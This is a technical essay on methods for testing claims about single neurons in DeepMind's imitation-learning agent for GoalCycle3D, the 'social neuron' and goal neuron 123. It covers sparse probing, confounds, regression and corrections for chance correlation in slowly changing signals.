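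### Limiting the probe to a few neurons

Sparse probing, which sits between these two methods, looks for the best probe that uses only a small number k of neurons. With k = 1, one can try every neuron. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, does this as a baseline, fitting one logistic regression per neuron and keeping the neuron whose regression gives the recorded labels the highest likelihood. For the belief state, this takes 512 small regressions. Trying every pair takes 130,816 and every triple about 22 million, so beyond two or three neurons the search needs a shortcut.

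A common shortcut is to rank the neurons by some quick score and train a probe on only the top k. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this on 113 yes-or-no tasks for language models, with k at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and reports the test AUC at each size. The whole curve is more informative than any one point because it shows how many neurons carry the signal. If a single neuron scores nearly as well as all 512, it is fair to call it a "social neuron". If the score keeps climbing up to 16 or 32, many neurons share the signal and the top one is only the most prominent.

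The other shortcut is to train on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The L2 penalty adds up their squares and rarely produces zeros. The two penalties also treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the split is 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 1.7 and 0.3, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron keeps its weight. The L2 penalty is 4 for a split of 2 and 0 but 2 for a split of 1 and 1, so it divides the weight equally.

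Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured how much this affects a published claim. Earlier researchers had reported a few neurons that signal when a language model is giving false answers. Cavus and colleagues repeated the L1 search on two models and three sets of questions, and the probe still detected false answers, with an AUC as high as 0.97 on biomedical questions. The choice of neurons was much less stable. In the model Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron. When they refitted the probe on resampled data, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of only 0.45 to 0.69. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top ones under an L2 penalty.

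They recommend five checks for any claim of this kind, all of which would work on the DeepMind recordings:

- Compute each selected neuron's correlation with every neuron left out. Cavus and colleagues raise a flag if more than about 30 per cent have a partner above 0.7.
- Refit on resampled data and compare the selected sets, with a flag below a Jaccard index of 0.7. For an agent's memory, the resampling should draw whole episodes.
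- Compare the neurons that the L1 and L2 penalties favour, with a flag below 50 per cent overlap.
- Intervene on random neurons from the same layers, to see whether the selected ones matter more.
- Repeat the search on other data and other models.

The size of the selected set affects how informative a comparison with random neurons is. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which also uses neurons to detect false answers, compares each selected set with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The selected neurons had their clearest advantage at the smallest sizes, and random sets of a few hundred neurons recovered much of the signal. For the DeepMind agent, the comparison would mean training new probes on random sets the same size as the social group, which has at most 19 neurons. If many of those probes did nearly as well, information about the expert's presence would be spread widely across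 the memory.

Blicharz and Grunwald ran both kinds of search on the same data. They kept every neuron with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that passed a significance test, and compared the result with the L1 selection. The two sets hardly overlapped, with Jaccard indices from 0.05 to 0.19. For four of the six generators, the AUC search kept 238 to 784 neurons and the L1 search kept 58 to 74, so they prefer L1. They also cite an ablation test in which accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 points with the L1 sets and by 0.52 to 6.90 points with the AUC sets. This second argument is doubtful because they describe the test as keeping only the selected neurons, but the L1 figures are identical to those they give elsewhere for removing them. If the test removed the neurons, the larger fall means that the AUC sets held more of the signal, as expected from a search that keeps duplicates.

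The AUC search lists the neurons whose activity varies with the expert's presence, while the L1 search finds a small set that is enough to predict it. Both take little compute for 512 neurons. Someone who wants to call a neuron *the* social neuron needs the AUC search to check whether other neurons also track the expert's presence.

All of these methods need a label chosen in advance. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared supervised probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break activations down into many rarely active features. They generated sentences with known properties, such as tense, sentiment and subject, and controlled how strongly the properties were correlated. The probes usually did much better, and the paper recommends supervised methods whenever one knows what one is looking for. The probes' performance fell only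 when the correlation between two properties in the training data passed 0.5.

The situation in GoalCycle3D is similar. When the expert leaves once at a uniformly random moment, the correlation between its presence and elapsed time is −0.58. The limit that Mueller and colleagues found for sentences may not apply to an agent's memory, but it is another reason to record episodes in which the expert leaves and then returns.

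### What MED's missing neuron shows

Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that the attention loss is "at least partly responsible" for the social neurons, because MEDAL, trained with that loss, has them and MED, trained without it, doesn't. This is plausible, but MED also scored zero on the task. An agent that never learned to get anything from the expert has no use for remembering whether the expert is present, so MED may lack social neurons as much because it failed the task as because it lacked the loss.

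Every agent's network receives information about a visible expert directly, through the LIDAR's avatar markers. The low accuracy of the MED probe suggests that most of this information doesn't reach MED's belief state.

Agents trained on reward alone can learn to represent other agents when that helps them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a recurrent memory to cook soup with a partner in the game Overcooked-AI. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could choose which of these jobs the partner did. The agents had no extra training objective about the partner, but linear probes could still decode the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe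 trained on random data, and they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. Probes did much worse on agents trained without a say over the partner's job.

This makes it more likely that MED's failure explains at least part of the difference, though the evidence is indirect. The partner in Overcooked was always present, so the probes measured its ability rather than its presence, and they used the whole memory, not single neurons.

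To separate the two explanations one would need agents in which the loss and the success come apart:

| | Learns the task | Fails at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention loss** | MEDAL | Train on the attention loss alone, with every reward set to zero |
| **No attention loss** | Train on an easier task, where reward is enough | MED |

A social neuron in the agent that never receives a reward would show that the attention loss is sufficient to produce one, while a social neuron in the agent that learns without the loss would show that the task is sufficient. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the loss might be unnecessary in a simple enough environment, so it should be possible to train this second agent (bottom left). Another easy experiment would be to keep training the finished MEDAL agent with the attention loss switched off and see whether the neuron fades.

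The agent trained with the attention loss but with the expert always in view would also be worth probing. The expert was never absent during its training, so expert dropout could not have produced a social neuron in its memory.

### Present, visible or recently seen

Dropout hides the expert from the sensors, so "expert present" is hard to distinguish from "expert visible" in the DeepMind data. No ray hits an avatar in any "absent" row, while at least one does in most "present" rows.

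A very simple signal would therefore look like a social neuron. Let s(t) be 1 if any ray hits an avatar at step t and 0 otherwise, and let a neuron compute a fading average:

m(t) = 0.95 × m(t−1) + 0.05 × s(t)

The variable m represents only how recently an avatar was in view. When the expert disappears, m falls below 0.5 after 14 steps and below 0.1 after 45, which looks like a crisp switch on a plot of an 1,800-step episode. It also looks like memory because it bridges short gaps between rays. It would decay the same way if the expert had stepped behind a wall.

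Comparing two kinds of disappearance can show whether a neuron tracks the expert's presence or only keeps a fading average of recent sightings. The recordings are aligned at the moment the last ray loses the expert, then split by whether dropout removed the expert or an obstacle blocked the view. A neuron that tracks presence should stay at its "present" level for longer when an obstacle explains why the expert is out of sight. A fading average will follow the same curve in both cases.

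The sensor readings after the expert disappears are the same whether dropout removed it or it slipped out of view, so even a perfect reasoner could only use the setting to estimate which had happened. Suppose dropout removes the expert with probability 20/1800, or 0.011, at each step, and the expert slips out of view with probability 0.03 per step near an obstacle and 0.001 in open ground. If the expert vanishes near an obstacle, the chance that it is still there is about 0.03/(0.03 + 0.011), or 73 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in open ground. A neuron whose activation drops much faster after the expert vanishes in open ground than near an obstacle would be good evidence that the agent represents the expert as continuing to exist out of sight.

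DeepMind's existing recordings probably contain plenty of cases where the agent can't see the expert, even in arenas without obstacles. The goal spheres also block the rays the agent uses to see, and they are 4.5 metres wide in a 20-metre arena. Whenever the expert enters a sphere while the agent is still outside, the agent loses sight of it.

Another possibility is that the neuron helps encode the expert's *position*, which the attention loss trains the agent to encode. Its activation might then vary with the expert's distance or direction and return to a resting value when the expert is absent. One can check this without new episodes by plotting the activation against the expert's distance and direction within the "present" rows alone. If the neuron encodes only presence, its activation should not vary with either.

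### Any avatar, any agent, or the expert

The team writes that the social neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency". That is a much stronger claim than that it signals an avatar, because a parked avatar has no agency. The only other avatar in training was a competent expert, so training would not have rewarded the network for distinguishing an avatar from an agent, or an agent from one worth following.

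New test episodes can pull these apart. The table shows what one would expect from a neuron that tracks each:

| Test | An avatar, seen lately | Another agent in the arena | An agent worth copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert waits out of sight for 200 steps | Falls | Stays up | Stays up |
| A parked avatar stands in open view | Up | Down, once it has failed to move | Down |
| A bot wanders at random | Up | Up | Down |
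| Expert and wandering bot are both present, then the expert leaves | Stays up | Stays up | Falls |
| Expert's path is copied by an object that the LIDAR labels as an obstacle | Down | Up | Up |

("Up" stands for the level the neuron has when the expert is present, whichever direction that is.)

A wandering bot is easy to arrange, since *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* already added random noise to the expert bot's movements. The agent could work out and remember the route with up to 30 per cent noise, and at 50 per cent it could still succeed by following the bot while it was present. Recording the social neuron as the noise rises from 0 to 100 per cent would show whether its activation changes when the expert stops being useful or stays the same throughout.

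Using two co-players also tests the position code, because the attention loss covers only the nearest one. If two experts take turns being nearest, the activation of a neuron in that code should jump at each swap, while the activation of a neuron that tracks presence should stay steady.

Given the training, the neuron will most likely follow the first column. That would still be a real finding about the agent, but "avatar detector with some memory" would be a better name for the neuron than "social neuron".

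### Who did it

The simplest social information is whether another agent is present, but an agent that imitates also has to register what the other agent does, such as entering the blue sphere. A neuron that responds when the expert enters a sphere could signal that another agent entered it, or that any agent did, including the observer itself. Neuroscientists call cells of the second kind mirror neurons. They discovered these cells in macaques in the early 1990s, and found that they fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

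Telling them apart takes four situations. Here are the average activations of three imaginary neurons in each:

| Neuron | Nobody enters | Only the agent enters | Only the expert enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered a sphere | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Another agent entered a sphere | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| I entered a sphere | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

An agent that follows closely enters each sphere at almost the same time as the expert, so nearly all of its recordings fall in the first and last columns, where the three neurons respond identically. More recordings of close following won't help tell them apart. Filling the middle columns requires some episodes in which the agent continues alone after the expert has gone, and others in which the expert does a lap while the agent is stuck on the far side of the arena.

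The master's thesis *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) applied a similar comparison to small artificial networks playing a cooperative game called Frog and Toad, in which loss of energy represented a player's distress. Wyrick paired scenarios in which either the network's own player or the other player was in distress, and built an index from the activations in each pair. Shared patterns appeared when the network was the right size for the game and the two players depended on each other. The networks learned by supervised training, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce the same patterns.

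In GoalCycle3D, the two middle columns also differ in ways unrelated to who acted. The agent usually earns a reward when it enters a sphere and nothing when the expert does, so a neuron that only tracks reward would look like one that signals "I entered a sphere". Having the agent re-enter the sphere it just left produces an entry without a reward. The expert also disappears from the LIDAR when it enters a sphere, because the spheres are opaque, so a neuron that seems to signal "the expert entered a sphere" might only signal that an avatar went out of view. One way to check is to have the expert walk behind an obstacle about the size of a sphere and see whether the neuron responds in the same way.

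## Finding neurons that track goals

Bhoopchand and colleagues found the goal neuron without a probe, by looking at how much each neuron's activation varied over an episode. The name "goal neuron" therefore describes the pattern they saw in its activation, and "goal" can mean several things in this task.

### What "goal state" can mean

An agent's memory might carry information about being at a goal, about the reward it expects, about the target it is heading for, or about how much of the task it has done. Suppose an agent knows that the cycle runs red, blue, green, yellow, and that it started this lap at red:

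| Moment | Inside a sphere | Next reward | Target | Spheres done this lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two metres short of blue | No | Very soon | Blue | 1 |
| Just inside blue | Yes | A long run away | Green | 2 |
| Halfway to green | No | Fairly soon | Green | 2 |
| Back inside blue by mistake | Yes | A long run away | Green | 2 |

A neuron that follows the first column switches on and off at every sphere, while one that follows the target changes its activation when the agent enters a sphere and holds it until the agent enters the next one.

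Several of these signals also appear in other agents and models. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) describes MERLIN, an agent that searched simulated rooms for a goal. Its estimate of future reward rose as it approached the goal, even while the goal was out of view. After the agent had reached the goal only a few times in an episode, a classifier could read the goal's position from its internal state. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) examines sequence models pretrained on the behaviour of agents that pursue one subgoal after another. A linear decoder's uncertainty about the current subgoal fell as the model processed more of the behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, 20 of 1,024 activations were enough to identify the goal and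 hardly overlapped with those that shape movement.

A single neuron's meaning can still be ambiguous. Dwivedi and colleagues describe neuron 10 in the memory of an agent that looks for a named object, and link it to the object's visibility. In their example, the neuron's activation is negative when the agent faces a bowl about three metres away and positive at about one metre. The agent was already facing the bowl at three metres, so the neuron may instead respond to nearness. It may also encode being close enough to stop, since the agent must be within a metre of the object to succeed.

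### How the team found neuron 123

The variance of a neuron over an episode of T steps is the average squared distance of its activation from its mean:

variance = (1/T) × [ (h(1) − mean)² + (h(2) − mean)² + … + (h(T) − mean)² ]

Ranking the 512 neurons by variance pushes aside those that barely change, so the researcher has fewer traces to look at. But a high variance does not mean that a neuron has anything to do with goals. Consider three imaginary neurons:

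| Neuron | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 inside a sphere, a tenth of the time, and 0 otherwise | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.032 |
| Drifts steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 over the episode | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 0 for half the episode and 0.15 for the other half | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.006 |

Ranking by variance puts the slow drift first and the third neuron last. The third neuron changes about as much as DeepMind's social neuron does in the published plot, so variance screening could easily miss a signal as clean as the social neuron's.

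Variance also doesn't depend on the order of the timesteps, so the screening cannot detect a repeating pattern. The researchers recognised that pattern by eye. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows the traces of 45 neurons from the belief state, about an eleventh of it, and picks out neuron 123 because its activation varies periodically while its neighbours' activations do not. Neither version of the work gives a cut-off for the variance or a measure of periodicity.

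A periodic trace is weak evidence that a neuron tracks goals. An agent that runs laps sees the same spheres, makes the same turns and collects its points at regular intervals, so any neuron that responds to one of these will also be periodic. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the hidden states of recurrent agents settle into repeating cycles as the agents act, across families of tasks, training methods and types of recurrent network. A search for periodic neurons in such an agent will therefore probably find some whatever the task, and the best-looking of many traces may also owe some of its regularity to chance.

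What made neuron 123 interesting was that its peaks lined up with the agent's visits to spheres.

### What the neuron did

The preprint's appendix describes the neuron's activation in four example episodes. In one the agent has a bot to follow, in one it is alone, in one the bot drops out, and in one the bot moves noisily. The team observed the following:

- When the agent enters a sphere, the activation rises suddenly, and it stays high as long as the agent is inside.
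- Shortly before the agent leaves, the activation falls slightly. It then drops sharply and levels off around zero.
- The neuron doesn't need the expert. After the bot drops out, the agent carries on alone, and the neuron spikes each time it enters a sphere where it expects a reward.
- The neuron doesn't need a reward either. In two of the episodes the agent enters the same sphere twice, and the neuron spikes both times although only the first entry earns a point.
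- When the agent is alone, the spike is smaller if the entry costs a point or repeats the previous one.
- When the noisy bot is present, penalties no longer make the spike smaller.

The team hypothesizes that the neuron "spikes in anticipation of reward" and so reflects "decisiveness and intention". They compare it to cells in animal brains whose firing rates change around the time of a choice and its outcome.

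In the published article, Bhoopchand and colleagues keep the main observation, that the neuron fires when the agent enters a sphere and while it remains there, and add that neither the expert nor a positive reward determines the spikes. They omit the dip before exit, the smaller spikes and the hypothesis about anticipation. The article refers readers to the supplement for full details, but on this neuron the supplement contains only the 45 traces and a sentence about their periodicity.

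All the evidence comes from example episodes of one trained agent. The team calls the activation "highly correlated" with entry into a sphere without giving a coefficient, and it does not report how many penalised or repeated entries it compared. The missing counts matter most for the last two observations, because a difference in spike height between a few visits in different episodes could easily be noise. If spike height varied from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of two independent spikes would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the average of a hundred would have a standard error of 0.01.

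### Rival readings

Several accounts of the neuron fit a successful lap. The table sets out what each predicts and how the observations bear on it:

| Reading | Prediction | Observations so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is inside a sphere | High during every visit, near zero otherwise | Fit, except for the differences in height |
| The agent has just earned a point | No spike on a repeat entry or after a penalty | Excluded |
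| The agent expects a point soon | Rises on the approach, falls on entry | Poor fit, though a rise a few steps early is possible |
| The agent is braking or turning | Spikes whenever the agent moves this way, in or out of a sphere | Not tested |
| The neuron counts through the cycle | A different level for each sphere, held until the next | Poor fit, because the activation returns to zero |
| The agent is in a particular part of the arena | High in the same place whether or not a sphere is there | Not tested |

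Expected reward is the reading closest to the team's hypothesis, and the task's own numbers show what it would look like. In the supplement, a bot that runs the full cycle of a five-sphere game scores 23.5 points on average. If those episodes ran the usual 1,800 steps, it earned a point about every 77 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99387, γ⁷⁷ is about 0.62, and the expected discounted reward at the moment before a point arrives is

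1 + γ⁷⁷ + γ¹⁵⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 2.65

The value drops to 1.65 just after the agent collects the point, because the first term is gone, then climbs back to 2.65 over the next 77 steps. A neuron that tracked this value would therefore rise gradually between spheres and drop on entry. Neuron 123 instead stays near zero between spheres, jumps on entry and remains high during the visit. Inverting the value doesn't help much, because the inverted value would jump on entry but then decline slowly until the next sphere.

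The agent's memory must still contain some estimate of future reward, since the value head computes one from the belief state, but other neurons may encode it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two small groups of neurons in language models, one that encodes expected reward and another that encodes reward prediction error, the difference between received and expected reward. Prediction error is also a poor match for neuron 123. In the example above, a point that arrives as expected gives an error of 1 + 1.65 − 2.65 = 0, ignoring one step of discounting. A penalty in place of an expected point gives −1 + 1.65 − 2.65 = −2 if the agent's prospects afterwards are the same. A neuron that encoded this error would stay flat on a good lap and change sharply on a bad one, but neuron 123 spikes on both.

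The simplest interpretation is that the neuron encodes whether the agent is inside a sphere, which the agent may be able to detect without memory. Rays that start inside a sphere either hit its inner surface, so many of them detect a goal at very short range, or pass through it, so a sphere that filled much of the view disappears. In both cases, the sensor readings change sharply on entry and exit. A probe trained on the raw observations would show how much of the neuron's behaviour the sensor readings alone can explain.

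This reading does not explain why the spikes differ in height. The team's explanation is that the agent is less sure of a reward on some visits. Another is that the neuron responds partly to the outcome, since the network receives the previous step's reward as an input. A third has to do with the agent's path. The bot always runs through the centre of a sphere, but touching the sphere is enough to earn the point. An agent that follows the bot will tend to go through the middle as well, and one that is alone may only clip the edge. In a sphere 4.5 metres wide, a level path through the centre covers 4.5 metres, while one that passes two metres from the centre covers

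2 × √(2.25² − 2²) ≈ 2.1 metres

If the activation depends on how deep the agent goes or how long it stays, spikes would be smaller for reasons unrelated to expectation when the agent is alone.

Two further tests could separate these explanations. One would compare visits of equal depth and length. The other would feed the network false rewards, such as +1 for some wrong entries and −1 for some correct ones. If the spike's height followed the false reward, the neuron would be responding to the outcome. If the height still depended on whether the agent had reason to think the sphere was correct, that would support the team's hypothesis.

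It is worth checking whether the neuron encodes location, because recurrent agents can store their own position in memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that a single decoder could predict an agent's past and future position from its recurrent memory in many different arenas. When the researchers removed a training objective for predicting position, the decoder did no better than chance. The DeepMind agent was not trained to predict its own position, so it is less likely to have a neuron that responds to one part of the arena. Averaging over many episodes would reveal such a neuron anyway, because the program places the spheres at random in each episode.

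### Averaging around each entry

Averaging a neuron's activation over all sphere entries is more systematic than inspecting individual traces. The researcher takes the activation from, say, 50 steps before each entry to 100 steps after it, and averages across entries at each offset. Sorting the entries first by outcome (correct, wrong or repeated) and by whether the expert is present gives six average curves. In the 200 episodes that the team recorded for the social neuron, an agent that scored about as well as the bot would enter a sphere roughly 4,700 times. Entries in the same episode resemble one another, so the uncertainty should be estimated from the variation between episodes.

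These curves would show whether the rise begins before entry, which a plot of 1,800 steps is too coarse to reveal. They can also mislead. Imagine three visits of 6, 10 and 14 steps and a neuron that is exactly 0.6 inside a sphere and 0 outside:

| Steps since entry | Visits still under way | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 to 9 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 to 13 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 14 or more | 0 | 0 |

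The average declines in stages although no single visit shows a decline. Someone looking for the dip before exit would mistake this decline for it. Aligning the visits to the moment of exit removes this error at the end of the visit but creates a similar one at the beginning, so it is best to plot both alignments. Stretching or compressing every visit to the same length before averaging is another solution.

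Neuroscientists used that solution on a task much like GoalCycle3D. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water at four places on a 3 × 3 grid in a repeating loop. The places changed from task to task, but the loop structure stayed the same. They recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice, divided each interval between rewards into 90 bins, regardless of its duration, and averaged the firing in each bin. Most neurons fired at a particular stage of the journey to the next reward, such as early, midway or just before arrival, regardless of where the reward was or how far the mouse had to run.

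This gives a fifth possible meaning of a goal signal, relative progress towards the next goal. A neuron that fires only in the final part of each journey would look much like a goal neuron on a coarse plot. For neuron 123, the same method would divide each journey between spheres into equal bins and the visit itself into a separate set of bins.

### Regression on several variables

Averages around an entry still combine the effects of everything that happens there. The agent may slow down, turn, collect a point and come close to the expert within a few steps. Regression estimates each variable's contribution while holding the others constant.

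Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.6 inside a sphere and 0 outside, and speed has no effect on it. The agent tends to be slow inside:

| | Timesteps when slow | Timesteps when fast |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a sphere | 80 | 20 |
| Outside | 100 | 800 |

The average activation is 80 × 0.6 / 180 = 0.27 at slow steps and 20 × 0.6 / 820 = 0.015 at fast ones, about an eighteenfold difference. But within each row of the table, slow and fast steps have the same activation, so a regression with both variables would give a coefficient of 0.6 for being inside and zero for speed.

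For the goal neuron, a suitable model would be:

h = b₀ + inside × (b₁ + b₂·r + b₃·e + b₄·r·e) + b₅·speed + b₆·turning + b₇·depth + b₈·position

Here "inside" is 1 during a visit and 0 otherwise, r is the reward for that entry (−1, 0 or +1), and e is 1 if the expert is present. Depth is how far the agent is inside the sphere. In practice, position would need several terms, such as one for each square of a grid over the arena.

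This turns the preprint's observations into numerical predictions. Suppose b₁ is 0.5, b₂ and b₃ are 0.1 and b₄ is −0.1. When the agent is alone, the neuron's activation is 0.6 on a correct visit, 0.5 on a repeat and 0.4 after a penalty. When the expert is present, it is 0.6 in all three cases. If b₂ and b₄ shrank to zero after depth was added to the model, the agent's path would explain why activation differs between the three cases when the agent is alone.

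The model can only separate variables that vary independently in the data. On a faultless lap r is always 1, so any b₁ and b₂ that add up to the same number fit equally well. The recordings therefore need enough wrong and repeated entries, both with the expert and without it. Wrong entries are rare when the expert is present, but episodes with a noisy bot would supply them.

El-Gaby and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on their mouse neurons. It included goal progress, place, speed, acceleration, and time and distance from the last reward. To check that a neuron's tuning was stable, they left out one leg of one task at a time, averaged the neuron's firing at each stage of progress and at each place in the remaining data, and used these averages to predict its firing in the omitted leg. By this test, 74 per cent of the neurons tracked progress to the goal.

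Dwivedi and colleagues worked in the other direction, predicting a variable from all the neurons and ranking the neurons by their contribution. They trained decision trees and computed each neuron's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that neuron is added to those already in use, over all possible orders of adding them. One result shows why the two directions complement each other. In an agent that navigates to a given point, the neurons that contributed most to predicting the distance from the starting place had almost constant activations. Two of the top 20 also helped predict the distance to the target. The team suspects the trees were combining a constant with information about the target. A regression that included both distances could test whether any of these neurons tracks the distance from the start.

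### Looking for the place in the cycle

A neuron that marks how far an agent has got in a sequence would be easy to miss if its activity were averaged over tasks. El-Gaby and colleagues found many neurons in mice that preferred one leg of a loop, such as the stretch after the second reward. When the reward places changed, 24 per cent of these neurons kept their preferred leg, against 25 per cent expected by chance. When the mice returned to the first task later that day, 78 per cent of the neurons had their original preference.

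The team found that some neurons instead fired at a fixed distance in the sequence from a particular step. Such a neuron might fire two rewards after the mouse visits location 7, wherever the mouse is by then. Together, these neurons encode the whole route, although none of them encodes the number of goals reached.

GoalCycle3D draws a new order and layout for every episode, so a search for a "third sphere" neuron across episodes could fail. A better search would align the recordings to every entry into, say, a blue sphere and average the activation over the full lap that follows. A peak two spheres later, whichever spheres those are, would show that the neuron retains information about the visit to blue. Neuron 123 is a poor candidate because its activation settles around zero after each visit.

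### Goals in DeepMind's XLand agents

In an earlier DeepMind project, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) looked for goal information in a whole layer at once. They trained agents on a huge variety of games in a simulated 3D world called XLand. In each game, the agent has a goal made up of conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. A goal can include alternative sets of conditions, called options, and the agent earns a reward at every step when all the conditions of at least one option are true. The network receives the goal as an input but never the reward.

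The team recorded 30,000 episodes and analysed the outputs of three parts of the network: the LSTM, the module that encodes the goal, and a later module that combines the two. For each part they trained a Kohonen network, a method from the 1980s for drawing a flat map of high-dimensional data. The map consists of points, called neurons. Each point has a fixed place on a disc and a list of numbers as long as the agent's activation vector. For each recorded vector, training finds the point whose list is closest and moves that list a little towards the vector. The lists of neighbouring points on the disc also move, by smaller amounts. As a result, nearby points on the map represent similar internal states of the agent.

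Suppose an agent has only two neurons and a map has two points, at (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.6). A recorded state of (0.4, −0.1) has a squared distance of 0.02 from the first point and 1.13 from the second, so it belongs to the first point.

The team used the labels only after finishing the map. For a yes-or-no property, they calculated the share of states at each point on the map that had it, and used these shares to classify states. They scored the result by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure, however rare the property is. They counted a property as represented if the score reached 80 per cent.

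By this test, the XLand agent represented whether it was in a rewarding state. Since it never receives the reward, it must work this out by comparing what it sees with its goal. It also represented the conditions of the option it was pursuing. None of the three parts passed the test for all the conditions in the goal, including those of the other options. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option.

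The positive results are stronger evidence than the negative one. A Kohonen network groups states by overall distance, so differences that involve many neurons dominate the map. If two situations differ by 0.2 in each of 100 neurons, their squared distance is 4. A property that changes one neuron by 0.15 adds only 0.02, which will barely affect which point on the map a state is assigned to. Variance screening is also biased towards large changes. A probe trained on the labels, like those Bush and colleagues later used to find plans in their Sokoban agents, might detect the conditions of the other options.

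The team also tested whether a single "Kohonen neuron" could identify a property, and found ones with a balanced accuracy above 75 per cent for four properties, including being in a rewarding state and being early in the episode. A Kohonen neuron is a point on the researchers' map that corresponds to a pattern across all the activations in a layer, not a component of the agent. A researcher can hold neuron 123 at a chosen value while the agent acts, but doing the same with a Kohonen neuron would mean replacing the whole activation vector, which would also change everything else the layer encodes.

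## Ruling out chance and built-in tuning

DeepMind ranked many neurons and then closely examined the most striking ones. With 512 candidates, the best can look convincing even if none is related to the expert or the goals, and slowly changing signals make such false matches far more common. A neuron's pattern can also come from the network's wiring, inputs or training objective rather than from anything the agent learned about its task.

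### How chance produces a convincing neuron

The correlation between two signals ranges from −1 to 1, and for unrelated signals it is seldom exactly 0. With n independent observations, it falls within about ±1.96/√n in 95 per cent of cases. Treating the 1,800 steps of an episode as independent gives a limit of ±0.046, so a correlation of 0.1 would look like strong evidence of a relationship.

But the steps are not independent. A slow activation barely changes from one step to the next, and neither does a label such as the expert's presence. A signal's autocorrelation is its correlation with its own earlier values. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the step-to-step autocorrelations of the two signals, and both fade steadily at longer gaps, then T steps are worth about this many independent observations:

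n_eff = T × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

When both autocorrelations are 0.99, the effective sample size is 1,800 × 0.0199 / 1.9801, or about 18. The significance limit rises to 1.96/√18 = 0.46, so about one unrelated pair in twenty will have a correlation stronger than 0.46.

A correct 5 per cent test would pass about 26 of 512 unrelated neurons by chance, and the strongest correlation among them would typically be about 0.7. A test that treats every step as independent would pass about 430 of the 512. Both counts are averages. Neurons in the same memory influence one another, so there tend to be many false hits in one episode and few in the next.

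The problem arises only when both signals change slowly. If either has an autocorrelation of 0, the formula gives the full 1,800 observations. The reward label is nonzero at only a few steps, one at a time, so it is affected much less than the expert's presence. Under the dropout settings used in training, presence has a step-to-step autocorrelation of 1 − 2p, which ranges from 0.956 to 0.998. For a neuron with an autocorrelation of 0.99, an episode is then equivalent to 50 independent observations at the low end of that range and 11 at the high end.

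Recording more episodes helps only if the test accounts for how slowly the signals change. At 18 independent observations per episode, 200 episodes provide about 3,600, and the limit falls to 0.033. A test that treats all 360,000 rows as independent sets its limit at 0.003 and still passes about 430 neurons.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for DeepMind's social neuron. Over 200 episodes, the best of 512 unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of only about 0.05, much too weak to predict the expert's presence accurately. The evidence for neuron 123 comes from a few example episodes, but its activation rose at one entry after another, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

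### Tests that allow for slow signals

The simplest remedy is to swap labels between whole episodes, which also serves as a baseline for probes. The researcher recomputes the neuron's correlation after each of many random swaps, and the p-value is the share of swaps whose correlation is at least as strong as the real one. Swapping whole episodes preserves how slowly each signal changes and removes only the link between them. A neuron that only counts steps will correlate as well with swapped labels as with real ones, so it correctly fails the test.

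Shuffling single timesteps breaks up slow changes in a signal. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, a 2022 simulation study, found that using such shuffles as a control can also make irregular signals look rhythmic. The team picked out neuron 123 for its periodicity, so a fair test would compare its trace with slow, irregular signals.

A circular shift slides the labels within a single episode by some number of steps and moves those that run past the end back to the beginning. The weak point is the join between the original end and start. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* (2026), which uses the method on recordings of people reading, notes that a slow drift over the session creates a jump there that the original signal doesn't have.

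Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the join that circular shifting creates by comparing the middle stretch of one signal with equally long stretches of the other, shifted by −N to N steps. Let m be the number of shifts, including zero, at which the association is at least as strong as it is with no shift. Harris proved that using m/(N + 1) as the p-value keeps false positives at or below the stated rate, provided the shifted signal is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The more obvious choice, m/(2N + 1), can give false positives at twice the stated rate.

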